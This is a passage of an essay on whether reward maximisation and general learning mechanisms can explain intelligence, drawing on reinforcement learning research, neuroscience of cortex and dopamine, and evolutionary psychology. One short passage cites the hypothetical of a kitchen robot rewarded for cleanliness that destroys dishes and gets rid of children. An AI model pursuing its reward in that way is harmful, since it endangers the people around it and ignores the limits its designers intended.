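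Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In a version of one of these tasks, a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, cleaning each with a mop or a broom. It must use different tools in the two rooms, and either arrangement is acceptable. The reward can depend only on the room and the tool the robot is using there. Between them, the two acceptable routines use each tool once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs must earn the same total reward. If each acceptable routine earns 10 points a round, the unacceptable ones also average 10, so at least one of them earns at least as much as the acceptable routines.

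Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed as a reward. Giving the agent a memory often solves the problem. If the robot's situation includes the last tool it used, a reward of 1 for switching tools is enough.

Another of their theorems, more relevant to general intelligence, shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Someone who wants an agent to do the same task in unfamiliar environments may therefore have to write a new reward for each one, or give the agent a richer description of its situation.

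*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies further classes of task that Markovian rewards can't always capture, including ones that involve several objectives or an aversion to risk. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) recommend that researchers understand what they lose by using reward and look for other ways to describe goals, but don't conclude that they should abandon it.

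### Can one number represent conflicting aims?

Some critics doubt that maximising a single number can even produce the abilities. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that it could lead to knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language. But they argue that much of intelligence consists of balancing conflicting aims, and that an agent should get a separate reward for each.

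The usual way to combine aims is a weighted sum, which can rule out good compromises. Suppose a taxi has three possible routes. One scores 10 for speed and 1 for safety, another scores the reverse, and the third scores 5 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, the third route scores 5 and at least one of the others scores 5.5 or more, so the taxi will never take the compromise.

Setting the reward to the lower of the two scores solves this problem and still produces one number, with the compromise getting 5 and the others 1. This is harder when the scores add up over many trips, because the lower of two running totals isn't a sum of rewards for single trips. The agent would have to keep track of both totals. So the objection holds against simple weighted sums but not against every single-number reward.

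Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger point about changes of goal. An animal that remembers only how rewarding each place was, and not whether it found food or water there, has to explore again when it becomes thirsty. An animal that kept separate records of food and water can go straight to the water. This ability to reuse learning for a new goal is close to the definition of general intelligence.

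An agent with a single reward might still develop separate internal signals because they are useful. Vamplew and colleagues accept that possibility, noting that evolution selects for reproductive success alone, yet has produced animals with hunger, thirst, pain and many other signals. But they think it is more practical to design agents with several rewards from the start.

They also argue that no fixed weighting of food against water could guide an animal, since food is worth more to it when it is hungry. But a reward can depend on the state of the animal's body, which Silver and colleagues count as part of the environment. A formula that adjusts for hunger and thirst would mathematically be a single reward, but it would still contain at least two drives, so maximising one number doesn't show that an agent has one motive.

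### What reward selects from

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat argues that reward gets credit for what other parts of the system do. Reward can make some actions more frequent than others, but something else has to supply the actions. For example, a mouse put in a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however much that would help it.

He says AlphaZero had a lot of help from its designers, who gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves, a method for searching future positions and the practice of playing against itself. It didn't have to discover that it was playing a game, or that players take turns. A later DeepMind system, MuZero, partly answers this criticism because it learned Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules, but its designers still built in the search.

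Silver and colleagues can accept much of this. They allow for innate knowledge, and they say that how fast abilities emerge depends on the agent's inductive biases. But the more they rely on these, the more they have to limit their claim that reward is enough to agents that already have a suitable body, biases and environment, which would make reward one condition among several.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a related objection using one of DeepMind's own examples, a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect it to learn to recognise dirty dishes and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also destroy the dishes and get rid of the children. To prevent this, a person has to add rules that the reward doesn't contain. This is a serious problem for anyone building such a robot, but it isn't evidence that the robot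 would be unintelligent, because harmful ways of keeping a kitchen clean can also take considerable skill.

### Behaviourism and the danger of an empty claim

Glukhov also thinks that *Reward is enough* revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained what animals and people do by their history of rewards and punishments. B. F. Skinner, its best-known advocate, tried to explain language this way. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison, and they say reinforcement learning is different because the agent can build up and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that Skinner never denied that internal states exist and only gave them a minor role.

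The hypothesis does resemble behaviourism, but that doesn't refute it. Critics of behaviourism objected mainly to explaining behaviour without reference to the mind, and a reward maximiser can have memories, plans and a world model. The hypothesis might explain why a squirrel has a memory, but it doesn't explain how memory, planning or world models work.

Glukhov's examples from economics raise a harder problem. Inventors typically earn little from their inventions, and criminals often earn less than they would in ordinary jobs, so neither seems to be maximising income. We could count a sense of calling as part of the inventor's reward, but if we may add whatever fits the behaviour, every behaviour will maximise some reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct such a reward for any fixed rule that assigns one action to each situation. The reward is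 +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it, so even a moth that circles a lamp until it dies would be maximising its reward perfectly.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can encode any behaviour in principle, but they make the stronger claim that abilities will arise from rewards that don't specify them. A reward of one point per pebble doesn't specify language, so it would be a real discovery if an agent trained on that reward learned to talk. This stronger claim answers part of Roitblat's complaint that their argument is circular because they define intelligence as achieving goals and then explain it by the pursuit of reward.

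"Reward is enough" doesn't say what result would count against its hypothesis. If the pebble collector never learns to talk, a defender could reply that its environment wasn't rich enough or that it wasn't good enough at maximising reward. A proper test would require fixing the agent, the environment, the reward and the amount of training in advance, and predicting which abilities will appear.

### How long would it take?

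Even if reward is enough in principle, learning from it could take far too long. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step offers 10 actions, and only one sequence earns a reward. An agent that acts at random will need about 10²⁰ attempts to find that sequence, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion attempts a second.

Silver and colleagues don't guarantee that learning will be fast, but they argue that a good agent doesn't have to wait for the reward before it learns. It can learn to estimate how much reward is likely to follow from each situation, to predict what it will observe, or to copy others. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that reward defines the goal while much of the agent's learning comes from other signals.

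The best evidence that one algorithm can learn many different tasks from rewards comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025). In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, they tested an algorithm called DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, including video games and the control of simulated robots. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually need an expert to adjust their settings for each new kind of task. DreamerV3 used the same settings for every task and did better than specialised methods.

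DreamerV3 learns a world model that predicts both observations and rewards, then practises inside it. One network estimates how much reward will follow from an imagined situation, and another learns to choose actions that lead to higher estimates. When the researchers removed parts of the training signal, they found that the world model depended more on learning to reconstruct what the agent observed than on learning to predict rewards.

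In the hardest test, the agent learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a large open world. It had no human examples to learn from, but it got a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way, such as collecting a log or making a pickaxe. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because breaking one can require holding down a button for hundreds of steps, which an agent still acting partly at random will rarely do.

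The algorithm trained a new agent for each task, and each task had its own reward. An agent that had learned to find diamonds couldn't play an Atari game. The result is strong evidence that one learning algorithm can train agents for many tasks, but it isn't evidence that maximising one reward makes a single agent competent at many tasks, which is what *Reward is enough* predicts.

### Learning from experience or from recordings

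In April 2025, Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in an essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI trained mainly on human data will soon run short of good new examples, and that such data can't take it far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. They think rewards should come from the world, such as exam results for an agent that teaches a language, instead of from a person who judges an answer before anyone has tried it.

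"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove mathematical statements, as its main example. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by people, then produced about 100 million more by reinforcement learning, with a program checking each one. A system can therefore go far beyond its examples when checking is quick and reliable. But AlphaProof still needed human examples to start, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a good checker.

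The essay also changes what "one reward" means. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could ask for better fitness, and a neural network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward. If the user complained, the network would learn to combine them differently. This would answer some of the objections about conflicting aims, because the formula could change with the user's priorities. But the agent would then pursue whatever its user wanted, and the breadth of its abilities would depend partly on how varied people's requests were.

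Hafner's group has since shown that an agent can sometimes learn without experience of its own. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap say that their agent, Dreamer 4, is the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. It learned a world model mostly from videos and then did all its trial and error inside that model. Silver and colleagues had predicted in 2021 that recordings would be enough only for problems already largely solved in the data. Dreamer 4 doesn't refute this, since its recordings showed people playing the same game. A harder test would be a task that nobody in the recordings knew how to do.

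## Do brains and animals learn by one mechanism?

DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with one algorithm and the same settings. Some neuroscientists think the *neocortex*, the folded outer sheet of the brain that people need for seeing, planning and speaking, works similarly. Its areas do different jobs, but under a microscope they look much alike, with cells in about six layers. In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle found that cells in a cat's touch cortex form vertical columns. In 1978 he proposed that columns throughout the neocortex share one basic circuit and perform the same basic operation. On this view, an area is visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and it would have done a different job with different connections.

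Mountcastle's proposal is about circuits and doesn't specify their learning rule. But if it is right, a brain area that gets unusual input early enough in life should be able to take on an unusual function.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. These routes can be changed in a newborn ferret because its brain is still at an early stage of development. Researchers in Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT cut off the auditory thalamus from its usual input, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. The auditory thalamus remained connected to the auditory cortex but now sent it visual signals.

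The auditory cortex normally has a one-dimensional map of the inner ear, running from low notes to high ones. In the rewired ferrets it developed a two-dimensional map of the visual field (Sur, 2015, *Cortical Development*). *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports the results of showing striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones. Many cells in visual cortex prefer stripes at a particular angle, and cells in the rewired auditory cortex were just as selective, but their layout was less orderly. Visual cortex has pinwheels, which are points surrounded by cells preferring all the different angles, and the rewired cortex had only about a quarter as many per square millimetre (1.1 against 4.5). Its cells also responded less strongly, and to larger parts of the visual field.

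Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how the researchers tested whether the ferrets experienced these signals as light or as sound. They rewired only one side of the brain in some animals, then trained these ferrets to go one way when they heard a sound and the other way when the normal side of the brain received a flash of light. When only the rewired side received a flash, the ferrets went the way they had learned for light.

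The researchers then damaged parts of the brain to find out which ones the ferrets were using for vision. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced the animals' responses to light but not to sound, while damaging the visual thalamus made little difference. So the ferrets were using the auditory cortex to respond to light. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though they couldn't see stripes as fine as normal ferrets can. The Pallas Lab, run by one of the researchers, later found that the rewiring also impaired hearing, because the cortex processed its remaining auditory input less well.

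Makin and Krakauer doubt that the auditory cortex acquired a new function. They think it already performed a general operation, such as detecting a signal, and applied it to new input. They point out that an animal can detect a light without using the cells' preference for particular angles. This understates what the ferrets could do, since telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than detection. But they are right that these tests didn't require the animals to use angles.

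Their explanation is also partly compatible with Mountcastle's view. If auditory and visual cortex perform similar operations on whatever input they get, he was right about at least those two areas. But both are primary sensory areas, with similar connections from the thalamus. Makin and Krakauer note that nobody knows whether the same thing would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning.

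### Differences that are there early

Other experiments show that areas start to differ before they have had much input. Sur describes genes that are active in only some areas before fibres from the thalamus are thought to arrive. When researchers move a piece of a rat embryo's visual cortex to the frontal area on day 12 of development, it can grow connections to the spinal cord, as frontal cortex does. If they wait until day 14 to move it, it grows the connections of visual cortex instead.

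The mature areas also differ in their cells. In primates, primary visual cortex has about twice the neuron density of other areas, while motor cortex has very little of the layer that receives most sensory input in other areas. In 2018 Tasic and colleagues compared gene activity in cells from two distant areas of mouse cortex. The areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, but had mostly different types of excitatory neurons, which activate other cells and carry signals over long distances.

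Makin and Krakauer report that many babies who have strokes are left with lifelong disabilities, which is evidence against the idea that any piece of young cortex can do any job. Some do develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, which usually dominates in language. But they use the matching areas on the right, which are also active during language in healthy people.

This evidence counts against identical, interchangeable circuits, but less against a single learning algorithm, because one algorithm can train quite different structures. Backpropagation, for example, trains both convolutional networks and transformers. The ferret experiments show that input helps determine what a brain area does, but many learning rules would produce that result, so the experiments don't identify the algorithm.

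### One brain with many objectives

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, propose that the brain has powerful general methods for optimising but applies them to many objectives, or cost functions, which may differ between brain areas. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces errors in predicting what the eyes will see. The objectives would also change with age, so that a baby first learns to see simple contrasts and later to recognise faces.

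Marblestone and colleagues describe how a brain might learn about faces in two stages. First, a crude built-in rule, such as "two dots above a line", picks out the images that one brain area should treat as faces. Once that area can find faces, signals from areas that deal with social rewards train it to distinguish important expressions. A duckling may do something similar when it memorises what its parent looks like and then uses that memory to guide other learning, such as how to forage. The researchers think evolution needed such sequences because a general method for finding patterns, however powerful, might not learn what an animal needs in the order it needs it.

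Marblestone and colleagues claim that the brain can work out how each connection contributed to a result, and that it has ways of specifying which objectives it optimises. This is a stronger claim than saying that the brain can be described as optimising something. Almost any process can be, and they acknowledge that physicists describe even the laws of motion this way. The simplest way to improve a network is to change one connection slightly, see whether the result improves, and move on to the next. A network with a million connections would need a million trials to adjust each of them once. Backpropagation gets the direction of change for every connection from one forward and one backward pass through the network. Marblestone and colleagues argue that the brain must have something comparably efficient, and list several circuits that could do it, but they don't show that the brain uses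 any of them.

They also expect the brain to use several kinds of learning. Genes may largely fix some circuits, and others may use local rules, such as strengthening connections between cells that are active together. So they don't propose a single algorithm with many objectives, though that simpler view is possible.

### A learning system and a system that supplies its goals

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain more sharply. In a series of essays that began in 2022, he describes a *learning subsystem*, which includes the neocortex, and a *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts life with powerful learning algorithms but no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem contains innate circuits for things like hunger, pain and startle, and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

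This raises a problem, because genes can't specify in advance which cells in the learning subsystem will come to represent, say, a spider. Byrnes proposes that part of the learning subsystem learns to predict what the steering subsystem will do. For example, an innate circuit might make a child flinch at small things that scuttle towards her, while another circuit learns which of her thoughts tend to come before a flinch. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" can frighten her even when she sees nothing moving, because an innate reaction to a crude visual pattern has become attached to a concept she learned.

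Marblestone defended this division in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025. He argued that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the objectives evolution built into the brain, and that these may help explain how people learn so much from so little data. He also pointed to recent surveys of brain cells, which found a greater variety of neurons in the older, deeper parts of the brain than in the cortex. One would expect this if genes specify many separate innate circuits in the deeper regions and a more general learner in the cortex. But the brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat and eye movements, so the variety of cells there needn't mean that the brain has many innate objectives.

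Nobody has a list of the brain's objectives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes research to find them, partly by inferring from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. The early differences between cortical areas also count against the idea that the cortex starts with no useful knowledge. Byrnes can reply that these are differences in wiring and settings that help an area learn, much as convolution helps a network learn from images, but then it is hard to separate a learner's structure from its innate knowledge.

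### Dopamine as a teaching signal

The best-studied connection between goals and learning involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons deep in the brain release. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After a light had preceded the juice many times, they fired at the light instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, their firing dropped when the juice was due.

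Reinforcement learning already had a formula that behaves like this, the *reward prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the total future reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey expects nothing when it first sees the light. When the juice first arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the monkey corrects its expectation by a tenth of each error, V for the light is 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two and about 0.88 after twenty. The juice then produces an error of only 0.12, while the light, which comes on unexpectedly, produces one of 0.88. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −0.88.

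Experiments have shown that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. Once rats have learned that a tone predicts sugar water, they learn little about a light later added to the tone, because the sugar water no longer surprises them. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons as the expected sugar water arrived, and these rats did learn about the light.

Different dopamine neurons carry different signals, which weakens the case that this one number is the brain's single teaching signal. Howe and Dombeck (2016) found that some dopamine fibres in mice were active when the animal started to run, while others responded to rewards. Menegas and colleagues (2018) found that dopamine in one region reinforced mice's avoidance of threatening objects. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes dopamine signals in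 the same region that reflect how unexpected the mouse's own action was, whether or not it brought a reward. Such a signal could build habits through repetition alone.

Some of the variety still fits the formula. Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that some dopamine neurons in mice respond as if the expected reward were large and others as if it were small, so together they could represent a range of possible outcomes. But the movement and threat signals suggest that the brain uses errors about several quantities. Jeong and colleagues disputed even the basic interpretation, arguing in 2022 that dopamine helps animals look back for the cause of an important event. Dopamine fibres are also much sparser in visual cortex than in the deep regions where researchers usually study them, so animals probably don't learn to see from this signal.

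### Do all animals learn in the same way?

Psychologists had a similar argument about animals long before anyone recorded from dopamine neurons. According to the *general process* view, all animal learning is *associative learning*, in which an animal learns that one thing tends to follow another and repeats actions that have been rewarded. According to the *adaptive specialisation* view, species have also evolved distinct ways of learning for particular problems, much as some psychologists think human minds have evolved modules.

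In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling ran an experiment that seemed to support specialisation. They gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that were then made ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise. Rats given electric shocks did the reverse. Rats can also learn to avoid a flavour when the illness comes hours later, a much longer delay than most associations allow. Defenders of a general process can reply that evolution has adjusted which associations form easily and how long the delay can be, without adding a new kind of learning. On this view, the rats would have one learning algorithm with a strong inductive bias about food.

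Associative learning can also do more than older theories suggested. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, proposed a model that can learn the best behaviour in many natural settings. A later version, which Ghirlanda and his colleagues named *A-learning*, keeps two kinds of value: how good a response is in a given situation, and how good the situation itself is. After each step, both move towards

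u + w

where u is the innate value of what the animal meets next, and w is the value it has learned to attach to it.

Suppose a crow can pull a string to bring meat within reach. Eating has an innate value of 1, the other steps have none, and each learned value moves halfway towards its target. The first time the crow gets the meat, the sight of meat within reach rises in value from 0 to 0.5. The next time it pulls the string, pulling rises from 0 to 0.25, even though pulling never feeds the crow directly. Value spreads back from the meal to earlier actions, much as it spreads from juice to light in Schultz's monkeys. But learning can't start without the innate value, u. A crow and a rabbit could have the same learning rule and still learn different things, because eating meat has no innate value for the rabbit.

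Lind and his colleagues have used this approach to explain behaviour that seems to need more than associative learning. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) applies it to experiments in which animals seem to plan ahead. Lind notes the irony that many researchers dismiss associative learning in animals while computers use it to beat people at chess. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) applies the same approach to learning from others.

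The broadest test so far is by Lind and Vinken (2021), in *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior*. They simulated A-learning on a selection of animal cognition tests, and it learned to solve them without specialised learning processes. It succeeded only when the simulated animal had senses that could pick out the relevant features and a body that could make the right movements. One test also required a short-term memory of what had just happened. Lind and Vinken conclude that the hard part of explaining animal intelligence lies less in the learning rule than in the senses, the movements and the internal factors that make an animal explore usefully.

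Those conditions matter because an animal acting at random would rarely produce a long sequence of correct actions. A kitten already inclined to stalk, pounce and bite has far fewer sequences to try when it learns to hunt. So evolution may have specialised what animals notice, want and tend to try, while leaving the learning rule much the same.

The simulations show that A-learning would be enough to pass these tests, given suitable senses and movements, but not that animals pass them this way. Lind and Vinken say only that they can't reject the idea. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* argues that a powerful form of associative learning can also explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning, and recommends studying animals' errors, biases and limits instead. In one case, a capuchin monkey learned to push food through a tube without letting it fall into a trap.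 When the experimenters turned the tube over, making the trap harmless, she kept avoiding it. This looks like a habit learned by association, but people in a later study also avoided a harmless trap, presumably because doing so took no extra effort.

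## Is there one general problem that human intelligence evolved to solve?

If evolution mostly changed what animals notice and want, we still need to explain why people can learn so many more things than other animals. Perhaps our ancestors faced a problem so broad that only a general intelligence could solve it. In 1992, however, the anthropologist Donald Symons argued that no general problem solver could have evolved, because there is no such thing as a general problem. People have to find food, choose mates and notice when someone is cheating them, and a good solution to one of these problems is of little use for the others.

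Cosmides and Tooby (1994) developed this argument most fully in *Origins of domain specificity*. They call a mental mechanism *domain-specific* if it evolved for one kind of problem, and *domain-general* if it works on many kinds of problems. An *adaptive problem* is one that kept recurring during a species' evolution and whose solution helped its members reproduce, however indirectly.

### The argument in steps

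1. Natural selection builds complicated mental mechanisms only for problems that ancestors met again and again over many generations.
2. Those problems were particular ones, such as finding food, escaping predators, avoiding incest and detecting cheats.
3. Different problems often need different solutions, and several specialised mechanisms will then do better than one compromise.
4. Learning by trial and error requires a criterion of success, but no single criterion tracks reproductive success in every domain.
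5. Many facts that affect reproductive success show up only over generations, so no individual could learn them.
6. A system without any built-in content has to consider every alternative, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially as problems get more complex. This is the *combinatorial explosion*.
7. A mind with nothing but domain-general mechanisms therefore could not have kept our ancestors alive. Any general mechanisms that people have must work alongside many specialised ones.

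Vervet monkeys illustrate the advantage of specialised solutions. They climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up to search the grass for a snake. They have a different alarm call for each predator, because listeners would not know what to do if they heard an all-purpose call.

A learner needs more than one criterion of success, as the example of relatives shows. In evolutionary terms, it is usually a mistake to have sex with a brother or to refuse him help when he badly needs it. A learner that had somehow discovered the first rule could not generalise from it to the second, and might conclude that it should avoid its brother altogether.

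Nor could people learn from experience how much to help. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative only when

C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, r is ½. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman 2 children and gain him 3. Since 2 is more than half of 3, selection favours refusing. But her mother is equally related to both of them and would gain more grandchildren if she helped, and her brother would gain too. The people most likely to teach her how to treat her family would therefore teach her to help too much.

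A reinforcement learner faces the same combinatorial explosion if it acts at random and only one long sequence of actions earns a reward.

### How much does the argument rule out?

The conclusion applies only to a mind with nothing but domain-general mechanisms. Byrnes proposes that innate circuits supply many different goals to a general learner, which is consistent with most of the steps in the argument.

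The claim about combinatorial explosion is the weakest, because Cosmides and Tooby define a domain-general system as one that has no content to guide it. Such a system would fail, for much the same reason that a learner without an inductive bias can't generalise. But a system with a weak bias that suits many domains doesn't have to consider every alternative. In 1994 they found it hard to imagine a domain-general system that could solve any of the problems hunter-gatherers faced, and they listed object recognition and language among the tasks for which people have special adaptations. Neural networks have since become good at both through general training methods, although they usually need far more examples than a child does.

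The claim about criteria of success holds up better. However well a system learns, something has to determine which outcomes count as good.

### Hunger sets a problem and leaves the solution open

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that people could not have evolved as pure general-purpose problem solvers. Such a creature could not determine which of countless possible problems it needed to solve, or which actions were relevant to solving them. They call this the *frame problem*, a name that philosophers and AI researchers also use for some narrower problems. But they argue that evolved motives can solve the frame problem without dictating any particular behaviour.

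Their main example is a hungry child. Her problem is hunger, and she knows she has solved it when the hunger goes away. She might cry for her mother, find out by accident that a lid comes off a jar, copy her brother, or plan a way to reach a high shelf. If pushing a chair to the shelf gets her food more often than crying does, she will start to prefer the chair. When she is cold, a different motive determines what counts as success, but she can use the same abilities to fetch a blanket.

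This reply exposes a gap in Cosmides and Tooby's inference that there must be as many specialised mechanisms as there are domains with incompatible definitions of success. The mechanism that defines success can be separate from the one that works out how to achieve it. An ability to plan could have spread because it helped people eat, stay safe and gain status, even though the three share no single goal.

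Chiappe and MacDonald go too far when they say that hunger effectively prevents a combinatorial explosion. Hunger reduces the number of goals to one, but a great many sequences of actions might still lead to a meal. To choose among them, the child also needs memories of what worked before, and probably some innate tendencies, such as watching what adults eat. Relief from hunger is also an imperfect test of success, since a poisonous root can fill her stomach.

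Chiappe and MacDonald argue that animals can find new solutions to old problems, citing the biologist Bernd Heinrich, who hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens soon worked out how to pull up a length of string, hold it down with a foot and pull again. Each movement may have been innate, but the sequence was new. Heinrich credited the birds with insight because they did not seem to learn the sequence gradually. However, associative learning might also explain the behavior, since each pull brings the meat visibly closer.

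### Improvising with specialised parts

Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. Their 2002 chapter *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. *Dedicated intelligence* solves a fixed set of problems well. A desert ant uses it to walk home in a straight line after wandering far in search of food. *Improvisational intelligence* uses temporary or local conditions to solve a new problem, as when someone crosses a flooded river on a tree that happens to have fallen across it.

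They consider improvisational intelligence a deep puzzle, because natural selection responds to conditions that last for many generations, and a fallen tree doesn't. Tooby was less formal at a conference in 2006. Asked what he made of general intelligence, he replied, "To heck if I know!", according to Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*

They tentatively suggest that evolution bundled together a growing number of dedicated intelligences and added what they call a *scope syntax*, a set of mechanisms that regulate how the mind uses information that is only temporarily or conditionally true. For example, "the berries by the river are ripe" may be true only this week, or only if one's cousin is telling the truth. Critics complain that they never explain how the bundling works. The scope syntax also has to handle information about any subject,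 so by proposing it they come close to accepting a domain-general mechanism.

In *General Intelligence*, Koenigshofer (2017) proposes a different solution to the puzzle. He argues that every problem combines new details with abstract relations that have always existed: some things are similar, some events tend to occur together, and some events cause others. The details change too quickly for selection to act on them, but the relations recur in nearly every problem. General intelligence could therefore be a small collection of specialised mechanisms, each adapted to a relation so common that the mechanism works almost everywhere.

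This gives selection the recurring conditions it needs, and it shows that particular problems can have something in common. But squirrels also live in a world of causes and similarities, so Koenigshofer's relations don't by themselves explain why human intelligence became so much more general. They don't supply a goal either, since understanding how fire spreads can help someone put out a fire or start one.

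### Was the general problem novelty?

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), Satoshi Kanazawa argues that general intelligence evolved as a specialised mechanism for solving problems that had no ready-made solution. He argues that life on the African savanna hardly changed during the Pleistocene (about 1.6 million to 10,000 years ago), so other specialised mechanisms could handle nearly everything. The exceptions were occasional new events, such as a fire started by lightning, an exceptional drought or a flash flood. In his view, general intelligence became important everywhere only because almost everything around us is now new in evolutionary terms.

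Kanazawa predicts that people with high g (the general factor in test scores) will do better than others on evolutionarily new problems but no better on evolutionarily familiar ones. He tests this partly with the *Wason selection task*. In one version, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Checking the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, but only 10 to 20% of people choose both. Many more succeed when the rule concerns cheating, such as "if you borrow my motorcycle, you have to wash it". Cosmides had attributed this difference to a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

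Kanazawa cites a study by Stanovich and West in which people who solved an abstract version of the task had scored 83 points higher on the SAT, an American university entrance test, than people who didn't solve it. On two versions about cheating, the gaps were only 36 and 9 points. But he acknowledges that the evidence from this task was mixed.

Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) ran a better test in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*. They gave 112 students at a selective English college 70 such problems, involving cheating, physical danger or arbitrary rules, such as one about the colour of containers for diet soda. The students did best on cheating and danger, as Cosmides would expect. But students who were good at one kind of problem tended to be good at the others, and g predicted accuracy on all three kinds. This contradicts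 Kanazawa's second prediction. He could reply that any puzzle on a computer is evolutionarily new, but that would also undermine his own evidence from the task.

Kanazawa also uses a survey of about 20,000 Americans, in which vocabulary scores correlated at 0.53 with schooling, at −0.12 with number of children, and not at all with ever having married. He infers that intelligence gives no advantage in marriage and parenthood, which are familiar parts of life. But he concedes that very bright people may not want to marry or have children, and choosing to have fewer children is not a failure to solve a problem.

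He later extended the theory to differences in average IQ between countries. *Why national IQs do not support evolutionary theories of intelligence* (2010) rejects that work on methodological, climatic and historical grounds. Its objections include how he treated the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores over the twentieth century.

### A shared trait and a difference between people

A more basic objection is that Kanazawa's theory explains something other than g. In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan point out that he describes a mechanism inside every normal person, whereas g is only a dimension on which people differ. They compare g to birth weight, which may affect health, athletic ability and survival but, unlike the heart, is not a mechanism that operates inside a person.

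In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research* (2010), Kanazawa replied that general intelligence can be an adaptation and still vary between people. All normal people can walk on two legs, for example, but some run faster than others. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues answered in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated* (2011) that running speed also depends on the heart, the lungs and the will to train. Differences in speed, or in g, therefore needn't come from any one mechanism.

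This objection also limits what Kaufman's experiment can show. The experiment refutes Kanazawa's prediction about g, but a mechanism for solving new problems could still exist if everyone had it to much the same degree. An evolutionary theory of g itself would have to explain why people differ and why their scores on different tests rise together. In one such theory, Geoffrey Miller suggests that test scores, strength and facial symmetry all reflect general biological fitness, and so help people choose good mates. Borsboom and Dolan consider the evidence for this theory insufficient.

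Penke and colleagues also object that Kanazawa defines novelty only as whatever our ancestors had not met. Selection can act only on problems that share a structure, and they ask what lightning, flash floods, television characters and electric light have in common. Koenigshofer adds that lightning fires are not new, since they have happened throughout evolution. If new problems came up often enough for selection to act on them, something about them must have recurred.

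An adaptation to the unfamiliar is still possible. The immune system can fight microbes that no ancestor ever met, by making a huge variety of antibodies and then making more of the ones that bind to the microbe. This works because even unfamiliar microbes have molecules that antibodies can bind to. A theory of intelligence as an adaptation to novelty would have to identify a similar feature that novel problems share, other than their novelty.

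### Climate, rivals and culture

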